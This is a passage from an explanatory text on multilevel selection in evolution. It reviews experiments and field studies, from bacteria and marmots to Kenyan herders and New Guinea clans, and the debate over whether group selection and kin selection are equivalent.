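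The bacterial experiment comes closest to group selection without human intervention, since nobody chose which wells would do well. But the researchers chose the number of founders, the length of the season and the complete mixing at the end. With many more founders or a much longer season, producers would have lost. Only observation can show whether bacteria outside the laboratory live under similar conditions.

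Selection between groups can fail even when an experimenter arranges it. In *Three Perspectives on Multilevel Selection*, Dimond (2014) selected groups of five female parasitic wasps for the number of adult offspring they produced from a standard supply of hosts, but the number did not rise. The proportion of males changed, but these wasps appear to produce a higher proportion of sons once they have encountered other females, so the change may not have been inherited.

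Dimond adds that whether this was a failure of group selection depends on the definition of a group. By some definitions, five wasps in a vial are not a group, so the experiment did not test group selection. Counts of successful experiments also depend on definitions. *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review* (2026) counts 180 laboratory studies as support for multilevel selection, where "support" means only that a study measured selection at more than one level.

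### People who know that their group may disappear

Unlike beetles or bacteria, people can foresee selection and change their behaviour beforehand. Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016), in *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, had 168 students at the University of Valencia play in groups of four for two blocks of ten rounds. Each round, players received 50 units of money and decided how many to contribute. Every unit contributed paid half a unit to each of the four members, including the contributor. The group therefore doubled its members' contributions, but each contributor made a net loss of half a unit for every unit given.

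The students were in one of four treatments, which differed in what happened after the first block:

- *Group extinction*: the lowest-earning third of the groups stopped playing. Their members stayed at their computers and received 50 units per round, while the other groups played on.
- *Group comparison*: each group learned whether it was in the top two thirds or the bottom third, but all of them played on.
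- *Individual extinction*: the lowest-earning third of individuals stopped playing, whatever group they were in, and the rest formed new groups.
- *Baseline*: there was no ranking and nobody had to stop.

The researchers announced the ranking and its consequences before the first round.

| Treatment | Average contribution, rounds 1–10 | Average contribution, rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Group extinction | 92% | 62% |
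| Group comparison | 42% | 35% |
| Individual extinction | 36% | 23% |
| Baseline | 35% | 25% |

In the first block, neither group comparison nor individual extinction differed significantly from the baseline. Neither rivalry between groups nor the risk of having to stop playing was therefore enough to produce the high contributions. It mattered whether extinction threatened individuals or groups. The threat to individuals is a reason to contribute less, because a player who contributes earns less than others in the same group, while the threat to groups is a reason to contribute more, because contributions raise the group's earnings.

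No group had yet disappeared when contributions were 92%, so selection cannot have caused them. People cooperated because they foresaw the threat of extinction. Contributions stayed above 80% in each of the first ten rounds. The surviving groups had contributed slightly more than those that later became extinct, but the difference was not significant, so removing the lowest-earning groups did little to change the average. No new groups replaced them.

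The surviving groups' later behaviour supports the same conclusion. Once the threat was over, their contributions fell from 85% at the start of the second block to 28% at the end, when they no longer differed significantly from those in any other treatment. If selection had picked out unusually cooperative groups, their cooperation would probably have lasted longer.

It is less clear why the threat worked so well. If players care only about money and expect each other to do the same, nobody contributes in the second block, so surviving is worth nothing and nobody should contribute in the first block either. In fact, survivors earned an average of 81 units per round in the second block, 31 more than members of extinct groups, or 310 more over ten rounds. But contributing everything rather than nothing in the first block cost a player 250 units. By this measure, contributing everything paid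 off only if it raised the group's chance of survival by about 80 percentage points. Self-interest could explain some of the cooperation, especially if players feared that others would stop contributing when they did, but perhaps not all of it. Eckel and colleagues did not ask the players what they expected, and they leave open whether the threat also made players identify more closely with their group.

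The threat made groups more alike instead of polarising them, since nearly all contributed a great deal. Some differences appeared after the threat ended. In the last round, two of the eight surviving groups still contributed more than half their money, while most of the others contributed nothing or close to it. Eight groups are too few to show whether this was the start of a real division.

Eckel and colleagues see their result as confirming Darwin's idea that groups of people ready to help one another have an advantage. The result supports the narrower claim that people help their group more when its survival depends on it. Darwin's argument also requires that the victorious tribe keep this readiness to help and pass it on, but these groups lost most of their cooperation within ten rounds. An experimenter could test selection itself by keeping the extinction rule secret and replacing the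 lost groups with newcomers who learn from the survivors.

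## Observations of group differences and group death in nature and in human societies

In nature nobody picks the winning groups, so biologists can only record which individuals survived and reproduced, and then try to work out how much of that success came from the individuals' own behaviour and how much from their group.

### Contextual analysis

The usual tool for this is *contextual analysis*, which Heisler and Damuth introduced in 1987. It is a regression of each individual's fitness w on its own trait z and on the trait x of its group:

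w = β₀ + β₁z + β₂x + error

The group's trait is often the average of z, but it can also be a property that no single member has, such as the group's density. The coefficient β₁ compares different individuals in similar groups, while β₂ compares similar individuals in different groups.

In the example of two groups of a hundred with 80% and 20% cooperators, let z be 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector. Fitness was 1.3 for cooperators and 1.4 for defectors in the first group, and 1.0 and 1.1 in the second. Cooperating lowers fitness by 0.1 in both groups, so β₁ is −0.1. Both types have 0.3 higher fitness in the first group, where x is 0.6 higher, so β₂ is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. These equal −c and b in the example, so the regression recovers the cost and the benefit from fitness records alone.

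Across the whole population, cooperators have an average fitness of 1.24 and defectors 1.16, so a biologist who ignored the groups would wrongly conclude that cooperating benefits the individual. Cooperators do worse than defectors in both groups. The difference of 0.08 between the population averages, which equals bF − c, still correctly predicts that cooperation will increase.

The coefficients depend on how one measures the traits. If z is an individual's difference from its group's average, β₂ in this example is b − c = 0.4 instead of 0.5, because the group's effect now includes the fitness its members lose. In a regression, a shared environment can also look like an effect of the group. Plants on good soil have large neighbours and produce many seeds, even if the neighbours don't benefit them. The coefficients describe selection in one generation. Whether the next generation differs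 depends on inheritance and F.

### Nineteen years of marmots

Yellow-bellied marmots are large ground squirrels that live in colonies and hibernate. Philson, Martin and Blumstein (2025), in *Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild*, applied contextual analysis to 19 years of records from a Colorado population. They grouped the marmots by shared burrows and places, and mapped friendly contacts within each group, such as grooming, greeting and play. The groups averaged between seven and eight members, most of them relatives.

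The researchers then measured four features of each marmot's position in its network and four matching features of the whole network. For example, they paired the number of partners a marmot had with the share of possible partnerships that existed in its group. The outcomes were survival through the summer, survival through hibernation and, for females, success in raising pups.

| Marmots and outcome | Individual traits that selection favoured | Group traits that selection favoured |
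|---|---|---|
| Adult females, raising pups | Fewer partners; shorter social distance to the rest of the group | None |
| Adult females, surviving hibernation | None | Harder to split; fewer closed triangles of partners |
| Yearling males, surviving hibernation | None | Harder to split |
| Adult males, surviving hibernation | None | Longer social distances between members |
| Adults, surviving the summer | None | None |

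Philson and colleagues suggest that groups that hold together may start hibernating at the same time and keep one another warm, while groups with a lot of contact use up time and energy.

The researchers had expected selection to be stronger on individual traits than on group traits, as critics of group selection usually assume. The average strength was 0.76 (standard error 0.26) for individual traits and 1.03 (standard error 0.43) for group traits. For survival, a value of 1 means that an increase of one standard deviation in the trait multiplies the odds of surviving by about 2.7. The standard errors are so large that the difference between the averages could easily be due to chance. The data support the view that group traits mattered about as much as individual ones, though some of the group results were no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number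 of tests.

In adult females, selection acted in opposite directions at the two levels. Females that were socially close to the rest of their group were more successful at raising pups, while those in tightly clustered groups were less likely to survive the winter. Philson and colleagues propose that this opposition may help explain why marmots benefit less from being sociable than many other mammals do. However, the effects of individual traits were all on reproduction and those of group traits were all on hibernation, so the two levels did not oppose each other over a single outcome. Nobody has yet added up these effects over a marmot's lifetime.

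The study answers one old objection, that groups outlast their members and selection between them must therefore be slower. Marmot groups change their membership every year, whereas marmots that reach adulthood live for about four years on average. This yearly turnover also gives the groups little opportunity to pass their structure on to daughter groups. The regression shows that a marmot's fitness depends on the kind of group it is in, which is a weaker finding than one kind of group replacing another. Philson and colleagues state that they have not shown any evolutionary response. None of the eight traits is cooperation in the sense of giving something up for the group.

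### What counts as support

The marmot study is one of the most recent in a large literature. *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review* counts 280 studies that support multilevel selection, 100 in natural populations and 180 in laboratories. "Support" means only that a study measured selection at more than one level, so the total does not show that selection between groups was usually stronger than selection within them, or that it favoured cooperation.

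The search found 2,950 papers, of which 414 were empirical studies of relevant subjects. The reviewers then dropped 166 because they presented group selection as only a possible or plausible explanation, and added 32 from a second search. This process favoured papers with confident conclusions, so the total doesn't measure how often researchers who look for selection between groups find it.

One of the retained studies concerns an Australian ant, *Rhytidoponera metallica*, whose colonies have no queen and consist of distant relatives. Workers in the same colony carry quite different venoms. The researchers concluded that selection between colonies had favoured this variety because it helps a colony catch more kinds of prey and repel more kinds of predator. That may well be right, but as the review describes the study, the researchers measured the venoms and inferred the selection from them.

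The review argues, probably correctly, that 280 studies is an underestimate, because many biologists whose results fit the idea avoid the words "group selection" and "multilevel selection". It also acknowledges a publication bias, since studies that found no selection at the higher level probably went unpublished or never used the term. The studies it found are therefore likely to exaggerate how common the effect is.

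More than half of the field studies either used contextual analysis or measured *indirect genetic effects*, the effects of one individual's genes on another's traits. These indirect effects are widespread but usually weaker than the effects of an individual's own genes.

The contextual analyses are the most informative part of the review because they measure selection on individuals and on groups on the same scale. Of the 26 analyses, including the marmot study, 21 reported usable coefficients, mostly for body size or a related trait such as height. Individual selection was stronger in ten of the 21. In sea rocket, a plant of the Great Lakes shores, one study found selection of similar strength and in the same direction at both levels. In jewelweed, a woodland plant, selection between groups was stronger than selection on individuals and acted in the opposite direction.

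One would expect β₁ and β₂ to have opposite signs where plants compete for light. A tall plant gains by shading its neighbours, so staying small is a kind of restraint that benefits the group. If β₁ is positive for height and β₂ is negative, smallness is the cooperative trait, and it spreads only if F for height exceeds |β₁/β₂|. Even if the group effect is twice as strong as the individual effect, F must therefore exceed 0.5 for smallness to spread.

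### How much human groups differ

Neighbouring peoples usually differ very little genetically. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, cite an analysis of 27 adjacent ethnic groups in the Kasai region of the Democratic Republic of Congo, in which the largest genetic F was 0.002. Samuel Bowles published a considerably higher estimate for human populations, but critics consider it inflated.

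Groups differ more in culture than in genes. In 2009 Bell, Richerson and McElreath calculated F between neighbouring countries from the World Values Survey, which asks people about their attitudes and beliefs, and found cultural differences about ten times as large as genetic ones. Countries are a poor model of the societies in which humans evolved, however, so Handley and Mathew measured F among herders in northern Kenya. They asked 759 people from four ethnic groups, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, about 49 norms of herding life, including whom one may raid and how to punish a thief.

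Under the rule bF > c, cooperation can spread only if the ratio of benefit to cost exceeds 1/F. For each value of F, the last column of the table shows the corresponding shares of cooperators in two groups of equal size with a mean of 50%.

| What differs, and between whom | F | Required b/c | Two groups with this F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes, adjacent ethnic groups in Kasai (largest value) | 0.002 | 500 | 52% and 48% |
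| Norms, clans or territorial sections within a Kenyan ethnic group | 0.002 to 0.058 | 500 to 17 | From 52% and 48% to 62% and 38% |
| Norms, Kenyan ethnic groups | 0.087 to 0.215 | 11.5 to 4.7 | From 65% and 35% to 73% and 27% |
| Norms and values, countries | 0.10 to 0.20 | 10 to 5 | From 66% and 34% to 72% and 28% |

At the genetic values, an act would have to benefit the group 500 times as much as it harms the performer. Few acts do, which fits Fog's conclusion that humans probably never met the conditions for genetic group selection. A ratio of 5 or 10 is much easier to imagine, for instance when a few guards save everyone's herds.

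Some measurements of culture are less favourable. Differences between ethnic groups within one country typically account for only 1 to 2% of the variance in answers to the World Values Survey, which implies a b/c of 50 to 100. Some of the apparent boundary between two peoples may also be a gradual change across the landscape, since the correlation between F and geographic distance in Kenya was 0.93. If so, people near the boundary resemble their neighbours on the other side, and it is less clear that whole groups are the units that compete.

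A more basic problem is that the rule needs F for cooperation itself, and these F values are averages over many norms. The rule also assumes that cooperating always puts the individual at a disadvantage. Handley and Mathew point out that this is often untrue where norms are enforced. Turkana men beat and fine a warrior of their own age group who shows cowardice on a raid. If the punishment is worse than the danger, fighting is in the warrior's own interest, so c is negative and the rule is satisfied at any F. Beheim and Bell add that what a high F means depends on how people interact with their neighbours. Where people mainly trade across an ethnic frontier, or help each other through bad years, selection might favour generosity to outsiders.

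Handley and Mathew tested whether cooperation increases with cultural similarity. Participants heard 16 short stories in which one herder could help or harm a stranger, and said what the herder ought to do. When F between the two characters' groups rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted probability that a participant favoured cooperating fell by nearly half. Distance had no significant effect of its own. F and distance are so closely correlated that their effects are hard to separate, but norms about raiding, which were the least correlated with distance, predicted cooperation best.

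Handley and Mathew argue that group selection explains the pattern. Suppose one norm forbids stealing livestock from anyone who follows it, while another protects only relatives. Populations with the first norm lose less to internal theft, so they should grow at the expense of populations with the second. Cooperation would then extend about as far as the shared culture does.

The Rendille were an exception, as they were more willing to cooperate with the Samburu than with another Rendille clan, although they have more in common with the clan. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and they depend on the friendship of the larger Samburu, so their elders may simply have decided on a sensible policy. The same could be true of other norms in the study, which recorded what people approved of at one moment and did not observe any group replacing another.

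### How often human groups die

In 1975, E. O. Wilson objected that evidence of frequent group death seemed to be missing. Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson collected such evidence from ethnographies of New Guinea in 1995. *The New Guinea Puzzle*, a post on Peter Turchin's website, summarises their figures. Among the Mae Enga, 18% of clans died out in a generation of 25 years. Across the ethnic groups the rate ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* cites the same work for a lower overall figure of 10%.

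The simulation by Boyd and colleagues in which cooperation spread from one group in 50 assumed that groups of defectors die at a rate of 1.5% a year. Over 25 years that amounts to 31%, the top of the New Guinea range. The same calculation with the other rates gives:

| Clans that die out in 25 years | Average lifetime of a clan | Time for cooperative groups to grow from 2% to 50% of all groups |
|---|---|---|
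| 1.6% | 1,550 years | 6,000 years |
| 10% | 240 years | 920 years |
| 16.7% | 140 years | 530 years |
| 31.3% | 67 years | 260 years |

The last column keeps that simulation's rule for refilling empty sites and assumes that cooperative groups never die. This is a favourable case, since bad luck destroys cooperative clans too. The middle rows agree with the 500 to 1,000 years that Soltis and colleagues estimated for a beneficial custom to spread. That is too slow to explain changes within a few generations, but fast enough to have mattered since farming began.

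A typical Mae Enga clan dies when it loses a war and most of its members go to live with relatives in other clans, so its defectors mostly remain in the population. Cooperation becomes more common only if the winners use the clan's land to raise more children, or if the refugees start to cooperate.

The refugees also make groups more alike genetically. If a sixth of all clans dissolve in each generation and their members scatter among the rest, newcomers make up about a sixth of every surviving clan. In clans of 100, that is about 17 migrants per generation, and the formula for drift and migration gives an F of only 0.03. Genetic group selection would then favour cooperation only if the benefit were more than 30 times what the cooperator loses. Refugees who move in with relatives mix less thoroughly than this estimate assumes, but it also leaves out marriage between clans, which adds migration.

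Cultural differences between groups can persist if refugees conform to the group they join. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* describes how the survivors of a defeated group often integrate quickly into the winning one. A group's culture can therefore disappear even when most of its members survive.

But *The New Guinea Puzzle* argues that the clans that die out so often are not separate cultures. Whole cultural groups in New Guinea seldom die out. In the Kenyan data, F was at most 0.058 between clans within an ethnic group and reached 0.2 only between ethnic groups. If New Guinea is similar, the clans that often die out differ little from one another, and multiplying their death rate by the large differences between whole cultural groups would greatly overstate the strength of selection.

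Frequent extinction may keep differences between groups small. In the simulations of Stone Age populations in *Modeling Effects of Local Extinctions on Culture Change and Diversity*, groups differed less when local extinctions were more common. The island model with resettlement from a common pool gave the same result for genes.

Groups can also multiply and die without fighting. On Bali, farmers belong to *subaks*, associations that share irrigation water and coordinate planting. *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection* suggests that farmers in well-run subaks had higher yields and more children, who founded new subaks downstream, taking the same rules and rituals with them. Genetic evidence fits this pattern of settlement. Some subaks competed without war, and at least one collapsed because of poor leadership. This resembles fission with inheritance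 more closely than the New Guinea wars do, although the link from good rules to larger families is reasonably assumed rather than measured.

### Deaths in early warfare

The best-known figure for the distant past comes from Bowles (2009), who estimated from excavated skeletons and accounts of recent hunter-gatherers that warfare caused about 14% of deaths. If this figure is representative, war was common enough to be a serious force in human evolution.

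The total does not determine how strongly war selected between groups, though. If 14% of people died in war in cooperative and uncooperative groups alike, there was no difference in survival for selection to act on. If 10% died in cooperative groups and 18% in uncooperative ones, the average is still 14%, but survival differs by eight percentage points. It also matters who died within each group. Where most of the dead were people willing to fight, war increased the disadvantage of cooperators within their groups as well as the advantage of cooperative groups over others.

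Direct evidence of warfare before the end of the last ice age is very limited, so some archaeologists doubt that it was common. Theories that trace human cooperation to war have also assumed that conflict between groups is uniquely intense in humans, which *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* challenges by citing similarities between human and chimpanzee behaviour. If chimpanzees also fight their neighbours fiercely, war alone cannot explain why humans, but not chimpanzees, came to cooperate on such a large scale.

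### The missing observation of polarised groups

Nobody appears to have observed polarised cooperation across real groups. That would require measuring cooperation in many groups of the same kind, and the field studies of plants and animals mostly measured size or social contacts. The Kenyan study comes closer, but it compared only four ethnic groups, and an average over 49 norms doesn't show how any one norm is distributed. Two peoples would have an average F of 0.2 if they disagreed completely about ten norms and did not differ on the other 39, or if they differed moderately on all 49.

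The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. Smith and colleagues had members of different camps play public goods games, and Beheim and Bell describe the resulting F between camps as high. This F measures differences in cooperation itself, among groups small enough to resemble those in the models. But we can't tell from F alone whether the camps fall into two clusters. If they did, researchers would still have to rule out that the generous camps were generous only because they lived in richer places.

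## The dispute over whether group selection is a separate cause

Even if field studies established that cooperative groups had outlasted uncooperative ones in some species, biologists could still disagree about whether group selection was the cause, because many would describe the same events as individuals helping their relatives. The dispute began in the 1960s as a factual one over whether groups ever compete strongly enough to matter. It has since expanded to include whether the theories of group selection and kin selection are mathematically equivalent, and whether they identify different causes.

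### Restraint for the good of the group

In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals breed less than they could, for the good of their group. He argued that groups that bred without restraint would exhaust their food and die out, and more restrained groups would replace them. The most notorious example of such thinking was the story that lemmings throw themselves off cliffs to keep their numbers down. Greene, McPeek and colleagues (2025) call this story thoroughly debunked in *Multilevel Selection in the Margins*.

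George C. Williams replied in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) that biologists should not appeal to selection between groups where selection between individuals explains the same facts. A bird that seems to hold back by laying four eggs when it could lay six may raise more young that way if it can find food for only four chicks. Williams also distinguished a benefit to a group from an adaptation of the group. A herd of fast deer loses fewer members to wolves than a herd of slow deer, but each deer runs to save itself, and the herd's success is only the sum of its members' successes.

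John Maynard Smith's 1964 haystack model suggested that group selection required demanding conditions, since cooperation survived in the model only when very few founders started each group. According to Greene and colleagues, the consensus in the 1960s was that group selection could work in theory but was highly improbable in nature.

### The revival

Michael Wade's beetle experiments of the 1970s showed that selection between groups could be powerful in the laboratory. Wade also argued that natural groups probably differ more than simple models predict. According to *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*, he reasoned that selection can act differently on the same gene in groups with different genes and surroundings. In 1975 David Sloan Wilson loosened the definition of a group. In his models, a group is any set of individuals that affect one another's fitness, even if they spend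 only part of their lives together.

Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober later objected to the common practice of dismissing group selection by comparing only average fitness across all groups. In the example of two groups with 80% and 20% cooperators, cooperators did worse in both groups but had the higher average fitness overall, so by this method their spread counts as individual selection. The same is true of every evolutionary change, because whatever spreads has the higher average fitness. Sober and Wilson argued that this makes group selection impossible by definition.

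### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 W. D. Hamilton published a different explanation of altruism, now called *kin selection*. A gene that makes its bearer help relatives can spread because the relatives are likely to carry it too. Birch and Okasha (2015) recall that J. B. S. Haldane had expressed the idea long before, in a quip about laying down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. Full brothers share half their genes by descent and first cousins share an eighth, so either sacrifice would save, on average, as many copies of the gene as it lost.

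Hamilton's rule is that helping spreads if

**rb > c**

where c is what the helper loses, b is what the recipients gain in total, and r is their relatedness to the helper. The act's effect on the helper, plus its effects on others weighted by relatedness, is its effect on the helper's *inclusive fitness*.

The rule bF > c has the same form, and F can be read as relatedness. In the groups with 80% and 20% cooperators, 80 of the 100 cooperators live in the first group and 20 in the second. The average cooperator lives in a group with 68% cooperators, and the average defector in one with 32%. The difference, 0.36, is F. In general, the two averages are F + (1 − F)p and (1 − F)p, where p is the share of cooperators in the population, so cooperators receive bF more than defectors do and give up c.

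In this calculation, an individual counts as a member of its own group. Hamilton's r usually excludes the individual, and the two measures are related by F = 1/N + (1 − 1/N)r. If groups of four form at random, r is 0 but F is 0.25. With b = 0.5 and c = 0.1, bF is 0.125, which exceeds c, so cooperation spreads. The calculation with r gives the same answer for a different reason. In a group this small, a cooperator's share of its own contribution exceeds the cost, so cooperation spreads even without relatives in the group.

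van Veelen (2009), in *Group selection, kin selection, altruism and cooperation*, concludes from such cases that only some group selection is kin selection. Weak altruism can spread among unrelated individuals because it benefits the altruist too. Strong altruism spreads only if altruists end up together more often than chance would bring them.

### The case for equivalence

Some small arthropods live in scattered groups and produce many more daughters than sons. Wilson presented this as evidence of group selection in nature, since groups with more females grow faster, while selection within a group favours equal numbers. But Hamilton had explained the same bias in 1967 without mentioning group selection. If a few mothers start each group and their offspring mate there, a mother's extra sons mostly compete with their own brothers for mates. Hamilton calculated that 25% of offspring should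 be sons when two mothers start a group, and 45% when ten do. In both accounts the bias shrinks as more mothers start each group, so we cannot choose between them by counting sons and daughters.

Traulsen and Nowak's model gave supporters of equivalence a harder test. Traulsen and Nowak doubted that kin selection was the right interpretation of their condition, b/c > 1 + N/G + m/q, and invited others to derive it that way. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007), in *Group selection and kin selection*, did so in two stages:

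1. While cooperators and defectors compete inside one group, only the effect of helping on the helper's own fitness matters. Selection therefore works against cooperation.
2. By the time groups split or exchange migrants, each group consists of the descendants of one individual. Relatedness is then 1, and the benefit to other members counts in full.

The weighted sum of the two effects is positive under exactly the condition Traulsen and Nowak had found. Lehmann and colleagues then changed the life cycle so that all individuals reproduce at once and every group splits in each generation. The condition became b/c > 1 + N/G + 2Nm, which differs only in how migration is measured. They concluded that treating group selection as a separate mechanism only causes confusion.

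Stuart West, Ashleigh Griffin and Andy Gardner have also argued that kin selection and group selection are the same process. Gardner holds that both descriptions follow from the Price equation and that the long debate was "largely over nothing". Smith's review *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* likewise treats the two as perspectives on one process. According to *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, they share a basis in assortment, the tendency of cooperators to be with other cooperators. Assortment makes groups more uniform, which reduces selection within them, and it directs help towards those who help.

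Equivalence does not by itself favour either description. Sober and Wilson accepted it, but replied that a process still exists even if it can be described in another way. In *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory* (2013), Steven Frank prefers kin selection on practical grounds, arguing that starting from groups makes many problems extremely difficult to solve and that kin selection still applies where a population has no clear groups. Doekes and Hermsen's overlapping circles partly answer the second point, but the circles' radius is arbitrary.

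### Where the equivalence breaks down

Van Veelen proves that Hamilton's rule always gives the right direction of selection if the effects of individual cooperators simply add up, but the rule can fail if they do not. Suppose individuals live in pairs, relatedness is 0.22, and nearly everyone cooperates. Two cooperators get 2.5 each, two defectors get 1 each, and in a mixed pair the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 3.

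An individual with a cooperative partner gives up 0.5 by cooperating and raises its partner's payoff by 2.5. Relatedness is 0.22, and 0.22 × 2.5 is 0.55, which is more than 0.5, so Hamilton's rule predicts that cooperation will last. But a rare defector has a defecting partner 22% of the time and a cooperative one 78% of the time. Defectors spread because their average payoff is 2.56, while cooperators get 2.5.

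The prediction fails because b and c are not fixed. A cooperator gives up 0.5 and provides 2.5 when its partner cooperates, but gives up 1 and provides 2 when its partner defects. Defenders of the rule therefore use averages, which they find by fitting a straight line to the fitness of all individuals. In this population the averages are b = 2.41 and c = 0.59, and the rule gives the right answer because 0.22 × 2.41 is 0.53, which is less than 0.59. But the averages depend on who meets whom. At a relatedness of 0.5 they would be 2.33 and 0.67. Calculating them requires knowing the outcome of every kind of meeting, so this version of the rule describes the result better than it predicts it. Van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, calls this reverse-engineering the costs and benefits.

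In larger groups, relatedness may be the wrong quantity altogether. Van Veelen considers groups of three in which cooperators get 1 each if all three cooperate and −1 otherwise, while defectors always get 0. Two populations could look like this:

| Cooperators in the group | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Average payoff of a cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of groups, first population | 30% | 10% | 40% | 20% | −0.2 |
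| Share of groups, second population | 20% | 40% | 10% | 30% | +0.2 |

Both populations have 50% cooperators, a relatedness of one third and an F of 0.56. Yet cooperation declines in the first and spreads in the second, because more of the second population's cooperators live in groups where everyone cooperates. Here the whole distribution of groups affects both the direction of selection and whether the population is polarised.

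These examples count as much against the simple rule for group selection as against Hamilton's, since bF > c also relies on a single number. This point was debated in print after David Queller used the Price equation to compare the two approaches in 1992. *Group selection and inclusive fitness are not equivalent*, by van Veelen and three colleagues, tested the claim of equivalence on a simple model and found that it did not hold. *Queller's separation condition explained and defended* (2014) replied that the same model, analysed as Queller intended, confirms his conclusion that inclusive fitness and the standard multilevel approach have the same limitations. Both results can be correct, because two summaries of a population may be equivalent to each other even though neither captures everything in a detailed model of groups.

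Van Veelen, Luo and Simon identify two further limits of inclusive fitness in *A simple model of group selection* (2014). Inclusive fitness always gives the right prediction in their set of models only if the definition of relatedness changes continuously with the models' parameters. That requires infinitely many definitions, which in their view makes relatedness meaningless. They also show that a partial differential equation can describe how the population changes over time, and that inclusive fitness cannot.

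The multilevel replicator equation shows why relatedness at the start is not enough to predict where a population will end up. Suppose one population starts with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution of groups, and another with half its groups at 85% cooperators and half at 15%. Both have a mean of 50% and a relatedness, F, of about 0.5. In the first, cooperation lasts if selection between groups is strong enough. In the second, defectors eventually take over however strong that selection is, because no group starts close enough to full cooperation. Hamilton's rule would still give the right direction of change in each generation if someone measured relatedness afresh every time, which is all that many biologists use the rule for.

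Only proof can settle whether the mathematics is equivalent. The proofs so far support equivalence where benefits add up, and a weaker, after-the-fact equivalence elsewhere. Observation can establish which kind of case is common. For example, benefits do not simply add up in the yeast whose growth does not rise in proportion to the sugar available.

### Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson

The argument became much fiercer in 2010, when Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson published *The evolution of eusociality* in *Nature*. They argued that inclusive fitness theory works only for a small subset of models and that relatedness had not driven the evolution of insect societies with sterile workers.

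Kin selection had seemed to explain these societies especially well. In ants, bees and wasps, males develop from unfertilised eggs, a system called haplodiploidy. Full sisters therefore share three quarters of their genes, so a female might spread her genes better by raising sisters than by having daughters. But as biologists studied more species, the association between haplodiploidy and such societies fell below statistical significance. Nowak and colleagues added that members of a clone are as closely related as possible, yet gall-making aphids are the only major group of clonal animals known to have evolved such societies.

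In 2011, 137 biologists replied in the same journal that the three had misunderstood evolutionary theory and misrepresented the evidence. Other critics answered that some of the limits the three had found in inclusive fitness theory apply to evolutionary theory in general, including the approach the three used.

The evidence about clones is also weaker than it looks. Hamilton's rule depends on the benefit to the recipient and the loss to the helper as well as on relatedness, so high relatedness does not favour cooperation if members of a clone have few opportunities to help one another. A case would count against the rule only if cooperation were absent despite high relatedness, a large benefit and a small loss to the helper. The failure of the haplodiploidy hypothesis is more damaging, but only to one application of the theory. It also does not show that selection between colonies was a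 separate cause, because colonies of close relatives differ from one another on either account.

### When a calculation identifies a cause

The Price equation divides evolutionary change into a part between groups and a part within them, but the part between groups can be positive even if groups have no effect on their members. Suppose resistance to cold adds 0.1 to an animal's fitness and has no effect on other animals. If 80% of one group and 20% of another are resistant, the groups grow by factors of 1.08 and 1.02. The equation attributes 0.009 of the change to selection between groups and 0.016 to selection within them, even though a resistant animal would do equally well in either group.

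Contextual analysis, the regression that field biologists use, handles this case correctly, because its coefficient for the group is zero. But it gives a puzzling result if food limits every group to the same number of offspring. Resistant animals still get a larger share of their group's offspring, and that share is smaller when their neighbours are resistant too. The regression gives an effect of nearly +0.1 for the individual's own resistance and nearly −0.1 for the group's, whereas the Price equation gives no selection between groups, since all groups produce the same number of offspring.

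The right method depends on whether group selection means that groups differ in success or that an individual's success depends on its group. Martins and Nomura conclude that neither method can identify causes without knowledge of the process that produced the numbers.

Van Veelen's objection to the Price equation is more basic. Statisticians who use regression to estimate a model's parameters take care to choose a model of the right form. He thinks using the Price equation means treating every process as if its effects were additive, whether or not they are.

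Experiments can partly answer the question about causes. If moving an animal to another group changes its fitness, the group has an effect. Even Frank accepts that where groups bring related individuals together, group structure is the causal basis of kin selection. The remaining dispute is largely about whether to call the group a level of selection or part of the individual's surroundings.

The choice of words can also hide real causal differences. An F of 0.36 might arise because group members descend from the same few ancestors, or because people conform to the majority around them. The rule bF > c is the same in both cases. But migration breaks up group differences based on descent, while those based on conformity survive if newcomers adopt the local majority's behaviour. Van Veelen therefore separates kin selection, a process, from Hamilton's rule, a formula that may or may not fit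 it. If people who share a norm seek each other out, the formula may work even though they did not get the norm from a common source. Van Veelen adds that inclusive fitness is irrelevant to many questions that matter for human culture, such as how people learn and how uniform their groups are.

### Counting individuals and counting groups

The term "multilevel selection" has two senses, and they differ in what one counts. In the first sense, often called MLS1, one counts individuals of each type in a population divided into groups. A group's success is the number of offspring its members have. In the second, MLS2, one counts groups of each type, and a group's success is the number of daughter groups it leaves. The same event can look quite different in the two counts:

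| Event | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| A highly cooperative group outgrows the others without splitting | Cooperators gain from selection between groups | No change in numbers |
| An uncooperative group breaks up and its members join other groups | No change in numbers | Uncooperative groups become rarer |
| An uncooperative group dies with all its members, and a daughter of a cooperative group takes its place | Cooperators become more common | Cooperative groups become more common |

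The bacteria in small wells are an example of MLS1, because the experimenters pooled all the cells and no well gave rise to new wells. Wade's beetle populations are an example of MLS2, because they founded new populations. Treating a count of groups as a count of individuals can be misleading. Among the Mae Enga, for example, most members of a defeated clan survive, so the death rate of clans overstates the effect on the people in them.

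Polarisation strengthens selection between groups and also makes groups easier to count by type, because one can sort them into cooperative and uncooperative ones. If all groups are the same size and each consists entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors, the share of cooperative groups equals the share of cooperators in the population. If the share of cooperators in each group can instead fall anywhere between none and all, and is steadily declining, a daughter group may not resemble its parent for long, and one can predict little about the population's future by counting groups by type.

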